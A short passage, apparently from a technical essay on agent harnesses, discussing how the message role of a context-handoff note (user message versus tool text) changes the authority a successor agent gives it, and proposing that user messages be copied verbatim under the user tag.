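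The role under which the note arrives also matters. *RECAP* puts it in a new user message, so the next agent could treat the old agent's guesses as if they had the user's authority. In Anthropic's application-building harness, agents communicated by writing and reading files. A note read from a file normally arrives as tool text, so the agent could give a user's prohibition less authority than it would in a user message, even if the note quotes it exactly.

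A harness can avoid both problems by copying the user's own messages into the new context under the user tag and using the note only for the state of the work. *RECAP* partly does this by keeping the original task prompt. Copying the user's messages takes little space in a long agent run, because the user may have written only a handful of the hundreds of messages.
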